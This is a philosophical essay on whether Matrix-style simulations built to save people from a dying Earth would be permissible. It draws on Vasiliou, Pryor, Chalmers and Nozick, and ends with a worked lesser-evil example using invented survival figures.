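# Simulated Worlds Built to Save Lives: Are They Permissible, and Who Is Responsible for Them?

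## The case of a simulation that keeps people alive

A protective simulation is a simulated world built to save the lives of people who would otherwise die in the real one. Machines in the real world feed and maintain their bodies, while a computer supplies their sensory experiences and registers the movements they try to make, so that they live their lives in the world it generates. No one has built one. Philosophers use it as a thought experiment to ask whether rescuing people in this way could be morally acceptable and who would be responsible for what happened to them there.

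The *inhabitants* are the people whose bodies lie outside the simulation but whose experience takes place in it. The *simulators* are whoever builds or runs it, or the *builders* and the *operators* if these are different parties. The *outside* is the real physical world, including the vats. A simulation is *shared* if many real minds meet in it and *solitary* if only one real mind is in it.

The case grew out of discussion of *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis' 1999 science fiction film. Iakovos Vasiliou presented it as a variation on the film's plot in *Reality, What Matters, and The Matrix* (2005), a chapter of Christopher Grau's collection *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* (Oxford University Press, 2005). Allan Hazlett (2006) pointed out in his review of the collection that Warner Brothers had carried the essays on its website for years before the book came out.

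### The film and its two wrongs

In the film's back-story, humans fight a war against intelligent machines they built. They block out the sun to cut off the machines' power, but they still lose. The machines now farm people for energy. Each person floats in a pod of liquid, connected to tubes, while a computer simulates an ordinary life in what seems to be 1999, because people who believe they are living ordinary lives stay docile. A few people have escaped this shared simulation, called the Matrix, and live on porridge in a sunless ruin. One of their captains, Morpheus, recruits a programmer called Neo to help free the rest. Another crew member, Cypher, is tired of the ruin and betrays his friends in return for a place back inside the Matrix.

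Vasiliou finds two wrongs, enslavement and deception, in what he calls the film's "moral background". He adds that deception is paternalistic, because a few decide for the rest, supposedly for their own good, which truths they can handle. He stresses that both wrongs imply a culprit. Without one, much of the inhabitants' predicament would look like everyone's. Nobody chose to die within about a hundred years, or to be unable to fly by flapping their arms. For millennia people believed that the Sun went round the Earth because that is how it looks. Involuntary limits and misleading appearances are part of human life, whether they come from God or the laws of nature. In the film, machines impose them for the machines' own benefit, which the viewers can see but the inhabitants cannot.

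(Vasiliou grants in a footnote that the humans have something to answer for, having tried to exterminate the machines. He takes their side all the same, on the ground that wrongs by some people could hardly justify enslaving the whole species for ever.)

The comparison with nature is limited, because no one has to justify gravity, but anyone who imposes a limit on other people and could lift it has to justify it, however kind they are. This will matter because someone still imposes the limits in Vasiliou's own version of the story.

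### The rescue

Vasiliou asks us to suppose that there was no war. Instead, people drove so many enormous SUVs that the emissions destroyed the ozone layer, and the planet could no longer support human beings or the plants and animals they live on. (Exhaust fumes are not the main cause of ozone loss, but the argument doesn't depend on the chemistry.) Scientists then build a huge self-sustaining machine to keep the human species alive and reproducing for 100,000 years, the time the surviving weeds will need to repair the atmosphere. The machine runs on the excess sunlight, so it doesn't need people as batteries. Vasiliou included that detail so that no reader would feel uneasy about humans serving as a power supply, willingly or otherwise. He also removes the Sentinels, the film's frightening robots. When the air has recovered and the sun is bearable again, the machine wakes everybody and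 they go back to living on the Earth.

The machine keeps people alive. The scientists add the simulation for a separate reason, which is that a person who spent a lifetime conscious of floating in a vat would be undergoing, in Vasiliou's words, "a most horrific torture". A defence of the vats is therefore not enough to defend the simulated world. Someone could accept the vats and still ask why the scientists did not keep people unconscious, or give them a world they would know to be simulated. Vasiliou does not discuss the first alternative, perhaps because there is little point in saving people for a hundred thousand years of dreamless sleep, though a reader who cares mainly about the survival of the species might disagree.

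At twenty-five years to a generation, 100,000 years is 4,000 generations, and roughly twenty times the span of recorded history. The people who wake will be very remote descendants of the people who went in. Although the simulation is a temporary shelter for the species, nearly everyone who ever lives there will spend their whole life in it.

From the inside, life in the scientists' Matrix would seem no different from life in the film's. Viewers of such a film would respond quite differently, Vasiliou thinks, since there would be no enemy to fight and no injustice left to put right, the people who pushed the SUVs having died long ago. (He asks whether a Morpheus who had learned to scrape by outside should go round freeing everyone, and leaves the question hanging.)

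Later in the essay, Vasiliou describes a version in which the inhabitants know where they are. Children learn in school, at a certain age, that their bodies are floating in vats. Perhaps they put on goggles to look at the outside, the way people now look at an x-ray or at their own blood under a microscope. They study the physics of the simulation as physics and its past as history, with dates before and after the Matrix. He suggests that people who grew up this way would find the vats about as exciting as learning that a solid table consists of tiny parts in rapid motion. The outside would interest scientists, as the sea floor does now, but it would have no part in human history apart from its physical effects on the planet.

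That exception for physical effects is large, because every inhabitant's life depends on the machine in a way that few people's lives depend on the bottom of the ocean. A fault in the vats would kill people who had never thought about them, and the date of the great waking depends on how well the weeds are growing, so children with goggles would have better reasons than curiosity to look outside.

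### The verdict, and what it leaves out

Vasiliou concludes that "there's nothing wrong with the Matrix per se". He argues that without enslavement and deception, people would prefer life inside it, and that the film's heroes, after emptying the Matrix, would have good reason to return if conditions on Earth were still terrible. He reasons that most of what people value, such as one another's company and their work, would survive the move.

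This verdict covers only whether the simulation is a good place to live. It doesn't show that building one is permissible, since it may be wrong to put somebody even in a good world without asking. The proviso about enslavement and deception also matters more than it first seems to. In the version without the goggles, the scientists have arranged for the inhabitants to believe false things, and in both versions the inhabitants stay until the machine lets them out. Because the scientists are kind, they are certainly not exploiting the inhabitants, but it is much less clear that they are not enslaving or deceiving them. Vasiliou comes close to admitting this on his last page, where he says that people want, now as always, to control their reality themselves.

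In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, another chapter of Grau's collection, James Pryor asks whether it matters who is running the Matrix, and why. In his first variation, machines with purely benevolent purposes create the simulation because they think people will have more pleasant lives there than in the harsher real world. Pryor refers readers to Vasiliou for a similar scenario. In his second variation, humans defeat the machines, take over the equipment and plug themselves back in because life inside is more fun.

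Both variations differ somewhat from the scientists' rescue. The scientists act because the species would otherwise die. Pryor's machines act to make lives more pleasant, in a world where people could apparently have gone on living, which is a far weaker reason for doing something so drastic to anyone. His victorious humans have no better reason than the machines, but they are doing it to themselves. Pryor thinks the worst thing about the film's Matrix is political, a kind of slavery, and he ends by allowing that life there might not be so bad without the slavery and with real people to meet. The two philosophers are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Each would tolerate a Matrix without the slavery, but it is hard to say what would count as removing it.

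The simulators' purpose may also affect how much the inhabitants get wrong. David Chalmers, in a further chapter of the same book, argued that most ordinary beliefs of people in the Matrix are true. Somebody made their world and it runs on computation, but neither fact makes it false that there is a table in the kitchen. Hazlett objected that this depends on why somebody gave them those experiences. Suppose a traveller draws an unfamiliar animal for a friend who never goes out. If the traveller met such an animal, the drawing informs the friend. If he made it up, he has deceived the friend, even if the drawing is identical. The film's machines copied the world of 1999 to fool people, and Hazlett thinks that this intention could make the inhabitants' beliefs false. Scientists who hand out goggles have no such intention. If he is right, the children in that version are better off in what they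 know as well as in how the scientists treat them.

In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) asked how the makers of a Matrix could justify a world whose inhabitants are wrong about their basic situation and also suffer as people do here, from AIDS, cancer, war and poverty. Vasiliou's scientists have an excellent reason for building a world, but they would need a separate reason for putting cancer in it. In the film, people who die in the Matrix also die in their pods, and Vasiliou does not say whether his scientists kept that feature.

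### Cases that look similar

The best-known device of this kind in philosophy is the experience machine. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could give a person any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank. Before entering, she chooses two years of experiences from a large library, and every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose more. While in the tank, she believes it is all real. Nozick thought people would decline the offer, and he inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

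Nozick's verdict does not apply directly to Vasiliou's vats, because the cases differ in three ways. The woman in the tank is alone, and the friend she seems to make there does not exist, whereas two inhabitants of a shared simulation who seem to shake hands are both real people, even if their hands are elsewhere. Her life follows a script she chose in advance, while theirs responds to what they do. She also went in for the sake of the experiences, and could have stayed at home. Nozick made this last point explicit when he returned to the example in 1989. He was asking whether plugging in would be the very best life, not whether it would beat "extremely dire alternatives" such as a life of torture. Someone could therefore agree with him entirely and still enter a protective simulation to survive if the air ran out.

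Part of Nozick's objection still applies, though. In 1989 he also imagined everybody in the same tank, sharing one coordinated illusion. He judged this less objectionable than the solitary version but still objectionable, because people want reality as well as company. He also assumed that nobody on the machine would make real choices, so even his shared version offers less than Vasiliou's. In 1974 he told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. That was fair for his purposes, but in a protective simulation everyone may well have plugged in, so the problem is a large part of the subject.

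In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has unknowingly spent his life on a huge soundstage as the star of a television programme. Everything around him is physical, including his food, but his wife and best friend are actors, whereas people in a shared simulation have real friends and simulated food. The world outside Truman's set is also habitable, and the producers keep him from it for the sake of the show, so they cannot defend the deception by saying that it saves his life.

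The people in a simulation can also be simulated themselves. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus extract from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers calls a biological being who connects to a simulation from outside a "biosim", and a being who exists wholly within one, including a simulated brain, a "pure sim". Neo is a biosim, and Agent Smith, a program that polices the Matrix, is a pure sim. Chalmers calls a simulation with both kinds "mixed". The inhabitants of a protective simulation are biosims by definition. It could not be built to rescue pure sims from a ruined planet, because they have no bodies on the planet to protect. Someone who makes a world of pure sims brings people into existence and ends them if he switches it off, whereas switching off the scientists' machine would wake the people connected to it.

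The line could blur in practice if the scientists filled out their world with artificial shopkeepers and passers-by. In *Never the Twain Shall Meet*, Richard Hanley raises the possibility that sufficiently sophisticated virtual characters would arguably be persons. If so, some of the people in a protective simulation would have no life outside it to wake up to, and they would not look forward to the Earth's recovery.

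### What can vary

Protective simulations can differ in at least seven ways that might affect whether they are permissible. The table compares the film with the scientists' rescue and adds some other possibilities.

| Feature | The film | The scientists' rescue | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Machines that won a war | Human scientists | Benevolent machines; the future inhabitants themselves |
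| For what purpose | To farm people for energy and keep them docile | To keep the species alive, and to spare people a conscious life in a vat | To give people a pleasanter life; to profit from them while saving them |
| How bad the outside is | Sunless and ruined, though a few survive there | Uninhabitable for about 100,000 years | Harsh but liveable; already recovered |
| Who consented | Nobody | Not stated for those who first go in; their descendants are born inside | Every adult who enters; a government on its citizens' behalf |
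| Who knows | Almost nobody inside | Not stated at first; in the later version, everyone from school age | Only the operators; anyone who asks |
| Who can leave | Those whom the rebels extract | Nobody, as far as the description goes, until the machine wakes everyone | Anyone at any time; adults, after a warning |
| Who holds control | The machines | The scientists at first, afterwards apparently the machine | The inhabitants, through some body that they elect |

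The film sets nearly every row at or near its worst, so it is a poor guide to which feature makes the Matrix objectionable. A viewer who recoils from it could be reacting to any of them. Vasiliou changes a few rows to see whether the recoil goes away. He changes the builders and the purpose, but on most of the other rows he is either silent or inconsistent. Readers who disagree about whether the rescue is acceptable may therefore be imagining different cases, some with volunteers and an exit and others with neither.

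Some combinations would also be hard to maintain, such as those that depend on secrecy. Chalmers points out that a simulation of only part of a universe has problems at its edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulation covers only Southern California, and a man driving towards Nevada sees the mountains turn into thin green lines. Simulators can fill in more detail as the inhabitants travel further. But the inhabitants of the scientists' Matrix have their own science and 100,000 years to practise it, so simulators who wanted to hide the simulation from them would have to stay ahead of their discoveries the whole time.

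The entry in the row on control is odd in a way Vasiliou does not mention. Unless his scientists leave successors outside the simulation, on a planet where nobody can live, its builders will all be dead within a century of the start and it will have no human operators. The machine will then maintain itself and wake people when the Earth is habitable. Vasiliou presents his case as one in which benevolent human beings replace the machines of the film, but that is true only for about the first hundred years.

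## What people inside would lose and keep

Even if the machine never fails, the inhabitants may lose something by living in it. Philosophers who think so usually start from Nozick's experience machine. Christopher Grau, who edited the collection in which Vasiliou and Pryor appeared, retells Nozick's argument in an essay that accompanies the official Matrix website's *Introduction* (2013). Set out in steps, it runs like this:

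1. The experience machine can give a person any experiences she wants.
2. If she cared only about how her life feels from the inside, she would have every reason to plug in.
3. Most people, having thought about it, would not plug in.
4. Their refusal does not rest on a misunderstanding or an irrelevant worry, such as the fear of a power cut.
5. So most people care about something besides how their lives feel from the inside.

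The conclusion is about what people value, and Pryor, who accepts it, says he is not discussing what they ought to value. Someone could agree that most people dislike the machine and still think them foolish, so the argument alone cannot prove that a life in the machine is worse. But anyone who says that the inhabitants of a simulation lose nothing has to explain why most people would disagree.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. People want to do things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, so someone who wants to be decent will not settle for feeling decent. They also want contact with reality for its own sake.

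These objections all apply to the solitary tank. If the simulation is shared and responds to what people choose, the objection that people want to actually do things is much weaker. An inhabitant who spends her evenings teaching a neighbour to read has taught him to read. She has never held a real book, but that would matter to few teachers. A mountaineer loses more, because her judgement and fear are real but her legs have never carried her anywhere. Nobody inside can plant a tree that will help repair the atmosphere.

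People inside could also still largely fulfill their wish to be a certain kind of person. Vasiliou says that people in the Matrix show their characters in how they react to its situations, even though those situations are in one sense unreal. They could be kind and honest because there would be other people inside. Courage requires danger, so whether they could be brave depends on whether dying inside kills the body in the vat. A simulation in which nobody could be harmed would be a better shelter, but it would give people fewer chances to be brave.

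That leaves contact with reality. Grau points out that Nozick's example doesn't reliably test how much people want it, because the tank seems to make its occupant the passive recipient of a programme, and people may refuse it because they don't want to lose their free will. Grau still expects many people to object to moving permanently into a virtual world with their free will intact. He is probably right, but this is a guess about a different case from Nozick's.

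### Do people want more than pleasant experiences?

Cypher, the traitor in the film, would deny that the inhabitants lose anything that matters. He knows that his steak doesn't exist and enjoys it anyway. Grau works out a defence for him that attacks the fourth step of Nozick's argument. Perhaps people who refuse the machine are superstitious about reality, or forget that once inside they would not remember choosing it. Perhaps they value acting in the real world only because it is normally the most reliable way to get pleasant experiences, and have mistaken the means for the end.

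Pryor suspects that this sort of reply appeals to people because they assume that everyone always seeks pleasant experiences for himself, and that people give to charity to feel noble. Pryor finds two confusions in this view. The first is to call a desire selfish merely because it is mine. If I want you to be better off, the desire is mine, but what I want is something for you. The second is to assume that because people feel pleased when they get what they want, they wanted the pleasure all along.

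He illustrates the point with the waiting room of the Oracle, the film's prophet, where a boy is bending spoons and a girl is levitating blocks. In one story, a visitor has an inexplicable itch, and someone suggests that it might go away if he gave the girl a spoon. In the other, the visitor wants the girl to have a spoon too, so he gives her one and is pleased. The first visitor had to guess what would make him feel better, while the second could predict that giving her the spoon would please him because he already wanted her to have one.

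Pryor also has a test in which he offers to pay ten dollars into your bank account in exchange for your friends ridiculing you behind your back. Your friends are excellent at keeping secrets, and Pryor, who is a powerful hypnotist in the example, will make you forget the deal at once. All you will ever notice is what looks like a bank error in your favour. If you refuse, you get no money and nothing changes. He reports that at least 95% of his students refuse. For anyone who does not mind the ridicule, he replaces it with a lover's infidelity or the torture of one's mother, which the person taking the deal would also never discover.

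Preferences stated in a philosophy class are weaker evidence than a survey. No real money was offered, and a student may be embarrassed to tell his lecturer that he would take the ten dollars, though the result is lopsided enough that embarrassment probably doesn't explain all of it. The larger limitation is that the test offered only ten dollars. The result suggests that students value not being a laughing-stock at more than that, but it doesn't show whether they would give up a hundred. Pryor also admits that he cannot say how bad the real world has to be before it makes sense to plug in.

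Another difficulty is *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is already in place. It could explain much of people's reluctance to enter Nozick's tank, since entering means giving up everything they have for something very strange. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked the reverse question, whether someone who had been in such a machine all along would leave it. Valuing reality should incline her to leave, while status quo bias should incline her to stay. If the same person would neither enter nor leave, her refusal to enter is weak evidence that she cares about reality as such.

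Her preference for staying is still some evidence, though. The life she would be leaving contains, or seems to contain, people she loves, and wanting to stay with particular people is a good reason for staying. Calling it a bias would assume that she ought to weigh the two lives as if neither were hers.

Pryor's ten-dollar test has the same problem, because the students who turn down the money are choosing to leave things as they are. Another of his examples avoids it. In it, someone will wipe your memory tomorrow and ship you to a new colony without your belongings. Today you can spend your savings on your life there. A thousand dollars, for example, will get you an apartment without cockroaches. You can also pay for friends and lovers who are real people or, for somewhat less, lifelike shells controlled by a program with no intelligence. You will never be able to tell the difference. Pryor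 says most people he knows would pay for the real ones and put up with more cockroaches.

Both lives in the colony are new, so status quo bias cannot favour either. Pryor's evidence is only his impression of his acquaintances, but the preference is easy to recognise. It is for real company, which a shared simulation provides. The example gives no reason to think that anyone would accept cockroaches to have real tables instead of simulated ones.

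Status quo bias would also work differently in a protective simulation. People fleeing a dying planet have no status quo to go back to, but the simulation will become the status quo for their great-grandchildren. The same caution that keeps people out of Nozick's tank might then make these descendants reluctant to leave their vats when the Earth recovers.

People spend money on things they will never experience. Grau borrows the example of life insurance from the philosopher Peter Unger. Some policyholders expect to watch over their families from heaven, but others don't and still pay their premiums. It seems far-fetched that most of them are just buying their family's good opinion while they are alive. Cypher's defender could still say that such concerns are common but irrational. Grau answers that justifications have to stop somewhere, and that Cypher has no deeper justification for caring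 only about pleasure than other people have for caring about their children or about reality.

### Love, novels and steak

Vasiliou agrees that people care about more than experience, but he denies that this gives them any attachment to physical matter. He distinguishes being wrong about whether a thing exists from being wrong about what it consists of. Someone who hallucinates an elephant makes the first mistake. A person who has never heard of molecules is wrong about what elephants consist of, or at least doesn't know, but when she learns some chemistry, the elephant still exists and is no less valuable. Vasiliou classes dreams and Nozick's machine with the hallucination, but he thinks a lifelong inhabitant of a shared simulation is more like the person who knows no chemistry.

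Love therefore survives. Two people who fall in love in the Matrix do not really give each other flowers, but they go through the same things together and come to know each other as persons. In a dream the other person isn't there at all. (The film often describes its inhabitants as dreaming, and Colin McGinn takes this literally in his essay on the official Matrix website, because Neo can bend the world by willing it and people can will mental images but not perceptions. Vasiliou's reply is that a dream is private to the dreamer, whereas everyone is hooked up to the same Matrix.)

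People inside would also keep art. If somebody writes a novel there and ten thousand other minds read it, Vasiliou sees nothing unreal about the novel or the Pulitzer Prize it wins. Much of the work on a novel already happens on a computer. In Nozick's machine, the author would only seem to remember writing the book, and nobody would have read it. Vasiliou thinks a writer or philosopher would do much better in the simulation than on the ruined Earth, where finding food would take up the day. His claim that dancing would also be unaffected is harder to accept, because the dancer's body would not move.

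Turning to objects, Vasiliou imagines a pill that supplies perfect nutrition and a "food-matrix" that supplies the experience of eating, including feeling full. He thinks people would readily give up real steak, because they value the experience of eating it and not the meat itself. His favourite pen would write as well if it were made of computation, and his favourite shirt would feel the same. He even thinks that Cypher, who asks the machines to wipe his memory, needs to forget that he betrayed his friends but not that the steak is simulated.

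People value pens and shirts mostly for what they do, but they value some other things for their history. A widow wants the ring her husband gave her, not an exact copy. People who enter the simulation as adults will lose every object of this kind. Their grandchildren can have such objects, because a simulated ring passed from mother to daughter has a history of its own.

By Vasiliou's own standard, people inside could also lose the real affection of dogs, a loss he does not mention. He says that a friendship is real if the friend really is another free mind, and that it would make no difference to him if the singer Tom Waits turned out to consist of computer chips. But the machine, as he describes it, keeps only human beings alive. Any dog in the simulation would be a program, and unless such programs have minds, its affection would be as empty as that of the shells in Pryor's colony.

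Parents and children are a harder case. The machine keeps the species reproducing, so a baby presumably grows up in one vat while her mother lies in another, and their bodies never touch. On Vasiliou's view this should not matter, because they meet every day in the simulation and feel each other's embrace. Many parents would find that hard to believe, though they might struggle to say what was missing.

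### Whether the inhabitants would be wrong about their world

Vasiliou allows that physics as we know it would be false of the inhabitants' world. To defend his view that most of their ordinary beliefs would still be true, Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, asks the reader to consider three claims about ordinary reality:

- A level of computation lies beneath the particles that physicists study.
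- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Minds are outside physical space and time too, but receive perceptions from the physical world and act on it.

The physicist Edward Fredkin proposed something like the claim about computation, many religious people believe in a creator, and Descartes held a view of minds like this one. Any of these claims might be false, but tables would still exist if all three were true, and a person who came to believe them would change only his metaphysics. Chalmers then argues that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation is in exactly the situation the three claims describe, provided that someone designed the underlying computation to simulate a world. So she should also conclude that there are tables, and that they consist of bits.

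The obvious objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics. He adds that it doesn't matter how the computation works underneath or whether anyone meant it as a simulation, as long as it connects to people's experiences in the right way. Hazlett's story of the traveller's drawing is an objection to this last claim.

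This argument covers only simulations with a computational element for every particle. Scientists trying to save the species would be short of time and computing power, so they might simulate only the surface of a table until somebody sawed it in half. The inhabitants' beliefs about most atoms would then be false, and it would take a further argument to show that their beliefs about tables were still true.

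The theory also has to explain what the inhabitants' words refer to. Neo believes he has hair, but his body in the pod is bald. Chalmers says that Neo's word "hair" has only ever referred to hair in the simulation, which Neo does have. Pryor gives a similar example, in which a child grows up calling his friend Takeshi "Jiro", the name of Takeshi's uncle. The child's word "Jiro" plausibly comes to mean Takeshi. Pryor thinks the same may be true of some of the inhabitants' concepts. Chalmers doubts that words such as "friend" and "action" change their meaning so easily, but he doesn't think they need to, because the inhabitants have friends and perform actions in the ordinary sense.

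This applies only to people who have always been inside. If someone connected you to a simulation of Las Vegas yesterday without telling you, your belief that you are in a casino would be false, because your ideas of Las Vegas and its casinos come from the real city. In a protective simulation, the same statement could therefore be false for a parent and true for her child. A woman who entered at forty and forgot she was in a simulation would be wrong to tell her daughter that they were in Paris, though a daughter born inside could correctly tell a friend the same thing.

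According to Chalmers, a simulation that started recently or will soon stop also gives its inhabitants false beliefs about the past or the future. Vasiliou's schoolchildren, who know when the Matrix began, avoid the mistake about the past. An astronomer who didn't know about the simulation, and calculated that the sun would burn for another five billion years, would be wrong by almost that long if the simulation soon stopped.

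On Chalmers's account, the beliefs of people in a simulated world are true because of what is going on in the computer, and there can be facts about the vats that nobody inside could discover. He rejects the view that the simulated world is real because it seems real. Pryor argues against a version of that view that his students like, on which things can be "true for" one person and false for another. He imagines Jeremy, who believes that he works on the fortieth floor of an office building and who would go mad and die if anyone tried to wake him. If there can be no facts beyond the evidence available to a person, then for Jeremy there are no pods. On the same principle, the film's machines could make it true for the people in the pods that the war never took place by removing every trace of it, though most readers will regard that as a lie.

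People who spend their whole lives inside may also be unable to think about their real situation. As Grau summarises it, Hilary Putnam held that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection with it. A person who has always lived in the Matrix has no such connection with real bodies or pods, so if she says "I am a body stuck in a pod", she is not talking about her real body or pod, and she cannot think about them either. Grau notes that the argument is controversial. If it is right, looking through the goggles in Vasiliou's version would give the inhabitants the connection they need, as well as satisfying their curiosity.

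Pryor counts the physicists' mistakes as a real loss, but he expects most other people would take it calmly.

### New ways of living

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his son Stephen think it is a mistake to worry about false beliefs at all. Their objection to the Matrix, as its official website summarises it, is that it limits creativity. Following Martin Heidegger, they hold that humans are by nature able to redefine human nature, and so to open up new worlds, by which they mean something larger than new novels. People locked into a pre-programmed environment seem to have lost that ability, even if they can write as many novels as they like.

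How far the people inside could change their society depends largely on what the programmers have fixed. The laws of physics are fixed outside the simulation too, and people there have still created new institutions, such as monasteries and the stock exchange. The film's machines fix far more than physics. They want a population living at the end of the twentieth century, and Pryor guesses that when the simulated calendar reaches about 2003, they erase everyone's memories and return to around 1980, which would make it futile to work for long-term social change. Vasiliou's scientists have no reason to do this, and he expects the people in their simulation to develop artistically and intellectually in ways that people struggling to survive outside could not.

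The objection does have some force against the scientists' version, because computing power is scarce. Suppose an inhabitant mixes two chemicals that nobody has mixed before. If the machine simulates every particle, the result will follow from the physics and may surprise even the builders. If the machine takes short cuts, it can only produce a result that the builders provided for or an invented one. The inhabitants could still found new religions and new kinds of family, but their technology would stop at roughly what the builders knew. New ways of living have often depended on new technology, so the Dreyfuses could reasonably say that the programme had closed off part of the future.

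Erion and Smith (2002), in *In Defense of Truth*, discuss a duty to face reality. They observe that we are ordinarily confident that the world is pretty much as it looks, and that Thomas Anderson, as Neo is known inside the Matrix, was just as confident about his life as a programmer who pays his taxes and helps his landlady. If there is such a duty, it is separate from any loss, because a man could be much happier in ignorance and still do wrong by choosing it.

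A duty to face reality is most plausible when other people need someone to do so. Cypher's crew depend on him, and he harms them to escape from reality. It is harder to see what a woman does wrong if she enters a protective simulation because the air has run out. She has looked at the facts and acted on them, and her descendants face reality too whenever they put on the goggles. The duty would count against her if, like Cypher, she asked for her memory to be wiped when she entered. It might also count against a later generation that stopped bothering to look outside, because their lives depend on the equipment there.

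### When the alternative is death

Pryor says that plugging in involves a loss, but that it can still be reasonable because the loss may be worth accepting if the real world is miserable enough. In the scientists' rescue, the alternative is death, which is worse than misery. Someone who refuses the simulation and suffocates can do nothing, has no chance to be brave or decent, and has no contact with reality, so refusing secures none of the things Nozick valued. The students who turned down ten dollars to avoid secret ridicule would presumably accept a good deal of it to stay alive.

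A person could still prefer to die. She might want her life as a whole to end on Earth rather than continue for forty years in what she regards as a sham. That preference would make sense, especially for someone who remembered Earth, and Nozick's point about being a certain kind of person may help explain it. A child born inside has no earlier life to be faithful to, and if Vasiliou and Chalmers are even roughly right, she has real friends and mostly true beliefs about her surroundings. She lacks a living dog and a view of the actual sky, but these losses are hardly a reason to think she would be better off dead.

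A solitary simulation would be much worse. Pryor remarks how bad it would be if the children someone loved so much turned out to be parts of a computer program, unable to benefit from that love. Such a life might still be better than none, since its pleasures and thoughts would be real, but reasonable people could disagree.

Being better than death is also a low standard, which life in many prisons would meet. Meeting it may justify a loss that the rescue makes unavoidable, such as the loss of the sky, but not losses that the simulators could easily have prevented. If they could connect a mother to her real children without risk to anyone, but instead gave her shells that convincingly imitated them, the fact that she would otherwise have died would not excuse them.

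## How conditions outside change the verdict

In the cases so far, people would have died without the simulation. Grau, introducing Vasiliou's essay in Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002), said its argument assumes that the Matrix was made benevolently and that the situation on Earth is horrible. Kind scientists can satisfy the first assumption, but the situation on Earth can change while the simulation is running. A rescue that was permissible when people entered could therefore become wrong without anyone inside noticing a difference.

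### Harming people to save them

It is usually wrong to harm someone, and shutting a person in a vat for life looks like a serious harm. A *lesser-evil justification* is the claim that such an act is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, calls it a justification of last resort. Harming a person can also be justified because she deserves it, has agreed to it, or is responsible for the fact that somebody has to suffer. People on a dying planet don't deserve to live in vats, and the children among them did nothing to the air. If they also haven't agreed to go in, the scientists have to appeal to the lesser evil.

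For a protective simulation, the justification has four conditions:

1. People face a grave threat.
2. There is no less harmful way to avert it (*necessity*).
3. The harm that the simulation does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents (*proportionality*).
4. The simulation ends when the threat ends.

McMahan discusses the second and third at length. The other two follow from the purpose of the justification, because without a threat there is no greater harm to prevent.

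Vasiliou's scientists easily meet the first condition, because nothing that people eat can grow on their planet. Pryor's benevolent machines do not, because they offer a benefit rather than avert a threat. Pomona College's *Wrongful life lawsuits*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the difference with two cases based on an article by Seana Shiffrin. In one, I break your arm while pulling you out of a burning car. In the other, I break it so that you can have time off work and some insurance money. Few people would hold me liable in the first case, but in the second you could reasonably sue.

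Whether the simulation is necessary depends on whether the same people could be kept alive in other ways, such as in sealed cities or underground shelters. Vasiliou says nothing about these, so readers have to assume that they would fail. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad holds that "simulation refuges" would have important advantages over ordinary refuges for surviving a catastrophe and recovering from it. But those advantages alone would not make a simulation necessary. If a shelter would save nearly as many people and let them keep the use of their legs, the scientists should probably build the shelter.

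Proportionality compares the good and bad effects of the simulation itself. Uniacke argues against merging this condition with necessity (*In Defence of Necessity*, 2023), and a simulation can meet one condition without the other. If the scientists gave a mother shells when they could have connected her to her real children, the harm would be small compared with a million deaths but still unnecessary. If vats were the only certain way to prevent sunburn, they would be necessary for that purpose but absurdly out of proportion to it.

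The scientists' actions are easier to justify because the people they harm are also the people they save. According to McMahan, harming one person for the sake of another is permissible only if it prevents a substantially greater harm. If both harms would fall on the same person, preventing a harm that is only slightly greater may be enough.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a million people live on a damaged planet. If they enter a protective simulation, faults in the vats will kill 1% of them within ten years, and the rest will still be alive. The faults strike at random, so some of the people they kill would have survived outside. The number who would survive outside depends on the state of the air.

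| Survive outside | Survive inside | Extra survivors | Die inside but would have lived outside | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50,000) | 990,000 | 940,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 60% (600,000) | 990,000 | 390,000 | 6,000 | 39% |
| 95% (950,000) | 990,000 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 4% |

To read the last column, suppose that living inside takes away a fraction *L* of what makes a person's life worth living, and that her chance of surviving outside is *p*. On average, she does better inside only if 0.99 × (1 − *L*) is greater than *p*, or equivalently, if *L* is less than 1 − *p*/0.99. If her chance of surviving outside is 5%, she gains from going in even if the simulation takes away nearly everything she values. If it is 95%, she gains only if life inside is at least 96% as good as life outside.

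Nobody can measure *L* that precisely, and people would disagree about it. Someone who thinks Vasiliou is right about novels and friendship might put it at 2%, while a mountaineer might put it at 50%. At the worst survival rate both would enter the simulation, but at the best rate the mountaineer would be foolish to. Although the simulation is the same in every row, by the last row there is almost no case for putting people in it without asking them.

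The example also shows that some people die because of the scientists' simulation. If 95% of people would survive outside, the simulation saves 49,500 who would have died there, but 9,500 who would have survived there die in it. About five people are saved for each one lost, which is roughly the ratio in the trolley case, a standard example in ethics in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. If 5% would survive outside, the ratio is nearly 1,900 to one.

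Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, defend the common view that the bystander may divert the trolley but doesn't have to, because the reasons on each side are only roughly balanced. Someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in philosophy will usually still be undecided if the law firm offers slightly more money. Similarly, if the reasons don't settle whether to kill one person to save five, the chance to save a sixth doesn't settle it either. They suggest, as an illustration, that diverting the trolley is optional if it saves between three and eighteen people, and a duty if it saves a hundred. They are replying to Helen Frowe, who thinks that a person with a lesser-evil justification must almost always act on it, unless doing so would require an unreasonable sacrifice from her.

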